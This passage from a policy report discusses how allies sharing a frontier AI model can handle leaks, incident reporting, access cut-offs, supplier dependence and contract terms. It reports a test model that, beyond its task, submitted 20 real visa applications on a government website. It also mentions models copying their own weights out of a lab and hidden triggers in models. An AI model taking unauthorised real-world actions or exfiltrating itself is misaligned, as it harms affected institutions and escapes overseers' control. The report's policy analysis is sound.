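If the sample bulletin that fools B's berth assistant appears on a public website, B should first remind port operators to confirm every berth change by telephone. It should then tell the developer, which now has hours instead of weeks to produce a fix, and C, which may run the same version. Officials should avoid publicly confirming that the text is genuine.

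The wording of a leaked text may help investigators find its source. If the text mentions line nine of the weather bulletin, it came from the full record, which only cleared staff in A and B could read.

B would have a much bigger problem if its naval port questions leaked. It could write new questions in a month, but the leaked ones would stay dangerous until B replaced the vulnerable equipment.

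Official inquiries into two American leaks give some idea of how leaks affect later sharing between allies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The House of Representatives' intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had removed about 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes. Many of the secrets belonged to Britain, an ally. A senior British official told the High Court that files seized from a journalist's partner included about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents.

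The committee found that the Defense Department had reviewed all 1.5 million documents for damage, while the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small subset. The Five Eyes kept exchanging intelligence, but other partnerships suffered. In 2015, according to German press reports, Germany's foreign intelligence service stopped sending the NSA internet data from a listening station in Bavaria for several months. A parliamentary inquiry had been examining the NSA's use of the station against European targets.

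In a 2023 report, the Air Force inspector general blamed both Jack Teixeira, the airman who posted documents in a chat group, and his unit. Colleagues knew of up to four occasions on which he had looked at intelligence he didn't need, and some deliberately held back details from security officials. The inspector general judged that a full report from any of them could have shortened the leak by months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon cut the number of people who received some briefings.

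Allies learned about the damage slowly. An official from another Five Eyes country told CNN that his government expected an American assessment but had started its own because it couldn't wait. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that the White House hadn't warned him about the leak, though the documents described his army's weaknesses.

In both cases the main alliance survived and officials tightened access within it. Tighter access weakens joint testing. If a leak led A to cut the seven cleared experts in the earlier example to three, their chance of finding the flaw would fall from 30 to 14 per cent.

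### Who has to report an incident

American AI companies must now report incidents, but it isn't clear whether they must also tell allies. On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The full statement is in Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic had just told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load.

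The task force called disclosure "not optional" but set no deadline or penalty. It expected Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public, and it expected all companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It didn't mention allied governments, so an ally could expect to hear directly only if an incident affected its own systems.

The announcement is broad enough to cover stolen weights, though the task force was reacting to a model that had misbehaved. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which a model takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. This definition would include a model copying its own weights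 out of a laboratory, but not a spy copying them.

The reporting system is unfinished. It is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build it. The task force has 120 days, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle its wider approach to AI. On 30 November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities among its areas for future work.

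A 2022 American law will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The rule implementing it was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice should report stolen weights to the AI Office within five days of learning of the theft. It is less certain whether other kinds of incident are reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face was reportable under EU law, but that future ones may not be.

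A civilian regulator in Brussels could learn of a theft before C's navy, which runs the same model at sea. C should set its own reporting deadlines in the contract, perhaps 24 hours for a first warning and five days for the details.

### Ended access

When a developer or government ends access, the ally should first find out what it may still do. An order might stop online use but let a host keep running its copy. Technical staff should then move urgent work to another model and save their test records before the accounts close. They should also tell everyone who relies on the output, because a commander may not realise that a threat report came from a different, weaker model. Diplomats can start negotiating at once, but staff should take these steps without waiting for the result.

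New Zealand's experience shows how long a cut-off can last. In February 1985 its government refused a visit by an American destroyer because the US would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The US stopped joint exercises and much of its military intelligence sharing, and in 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand. Australia kept working with both countries but couldn't pass on American secrets. New Zealand still belonged to the Five Eyes, and much of its signals intelligence work with the other members continued. The two governments formally restored close relations in 2010, and an American warship next visited in 2016.

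The American pause in sharing intelligence with Ukraine was much shorter. The CIA's director confirmed it on 5 March 2025, days after a public argument between the two presidents, and the US resumed sharing on 11 March after talks in Saudi Arabia. During the pause, the American company Maxar disabled Ukrainian accounts on a US government satellite image service. Ukrainian troops were losing ground in Russia's Kursk region that week, but they had been under pressure there for months, so it's hard to say how much the pause contributed.

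Both cut-offs began with a political dispute, and neither ally had mishandled a secret. Good security therefore doesn't guarantee continued access. Ukraine also responded by relying more on other countries. In January 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron claimed that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, though outsiders can't check that figure.

AI users have already lost access in this way. Two Anthropic models were shut down worldwide in June 2026, and UK AISI lost its early access that autumn.

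### The developer as a security risk

The Pentagon has made its own argument about dependence on suppliers in a dispute with Anthropic, whose contracts did not let it use Claude to kill autonomously in war or to spy on Americans en masse. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered their removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out this timeline from the court's opinion.

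On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, the judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a source of that risk.

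This argument has a sound technical basis, because a developer can change a remotely used model overnight, and even a host with its own copy can't rule out a hidden trigger.

But the same is true of every developer, so the argument doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyers object that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The lawyers also argue that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

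On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government. The September ruling stands in the meantime.

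The argument applies more strongly to B and C than to the Pentagon. A foreign developer and its government can both influence the model B and C use. B and C also have far less bargaining power, since neither buys as much as the US does. A dispute between the developer and its own government could hurt them too. The ruling covers both contractors' and the department's use of Claude in Pentagon systems, so a British company working on a joint programme might have to remove it.

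### Building a model at home

Before the July 2026 NATO summit, Stanciuc reported that European governments had been pressing Washington for access while building their own defence AI. RUSI describes a British coalition, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. The European Commission has proposed a law to expand cloud and AI computing, along with a strategy for open-source tools.

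The British coalition doesn't appear to have published a budget, but public programmes give some idea of the scale. Britain has promised up to £500 million for a unit that supports domestic AI companies. A 2025 European plan set aside €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

Such a data centre would have enough computing for a large model. The repealed American export rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach that figure:

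10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 chips, would need about a year and a half to train the model, which would be out of date by then. Neither figure includes failed runs or the many experiments before the final one. Developers also have to repeat the work for each new generation of models, and they need specialists whom American companies pay very well.

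A home-built model wouldn't end dependence on the US either, because most of the advanced chips come from American companies and American export rules apply to them. RUSI doubts that any country can achieve full independence.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a cheaper alternative, and no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that they trail the best closed models by about half a year on cyber tasks. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as RUSI notes, whereas a NATO navy would worry about hidden triggers in a Chinese model. For most allies, a domestic or open model makes more sense as a fallback than as a replacement for American models.

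### Terms to agree beforehand

B can work out how much notice it needs from how long it would take to switch models. If testing a replacement takes 20 working days and connecting it to the port's systems takes another ten, B needs at least six weeks' notice to avoid a gap in service. The developer will want an exception for emergencies, such as a flaw that criminals are already exploiting. The agreement could let the developer cut access immediately in an emergency, provided it gives a written reason within 24 hours and reviews the decision within a week.

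A promise from the developer alone isn't enough, because the developer may get little warning itself. Anthropic had only about 90 minutes' notice in June 2026. A's government should therefore make the same promise. The developer could also commit to fighting an order in court, as Microsoft promised its European customers in 2025, though a lawsuit might take much longer than the port could wait.

The fallback model should already have passed the same tests as the main one, and staff should practise switching to it. It should preferably be from a different country than the main one. Suppose B has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its main model, and a 10 per cent chance that the fallback is unavailable when that happens. If the two risks are independent, B has a 1 per cent chance a year of being left with neither. If both models are American and half of all cut-offs affect every American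 model, the chance rises to 5.5 per cent (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)).

C needs terms for deletion because it will hold a full copy. If C has kept every copy encrypted, and the keys have never left a few hardware devices, inspectors can watch it destroy those devices. They can also check the drives' serial numbers against the delivery records and the logs for unexplained copying. This would be good evidence that C has deleted every copy it declared, but it wouldn't prove that C never made another. Any drives that have held intercepted messages will have to stay in C, so C should destroy them there.

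If C's retraining put its secrets into a separate adapter, C can delete the developer's weights and keep the adapter, perhaps as a guide for retraining another model. If the retraining changed the weights themselves, C has to delete its own work along with the developer's. C should ask for the right to keep running its copy for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, so that ships already at sea can finish their patrols.

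Finally, A, B and C should agree to assess damage together. Within a few days of a leak or theft, a small team from all three could establish which version got out, when, and who might have it. The developer's engineers would supply the technical facts. Each country would then judge the harm to its own secrets privately and tell the others what they need to change. The countries should name the team's members in the agreement and get them cleared in advance, because vetting could take months.
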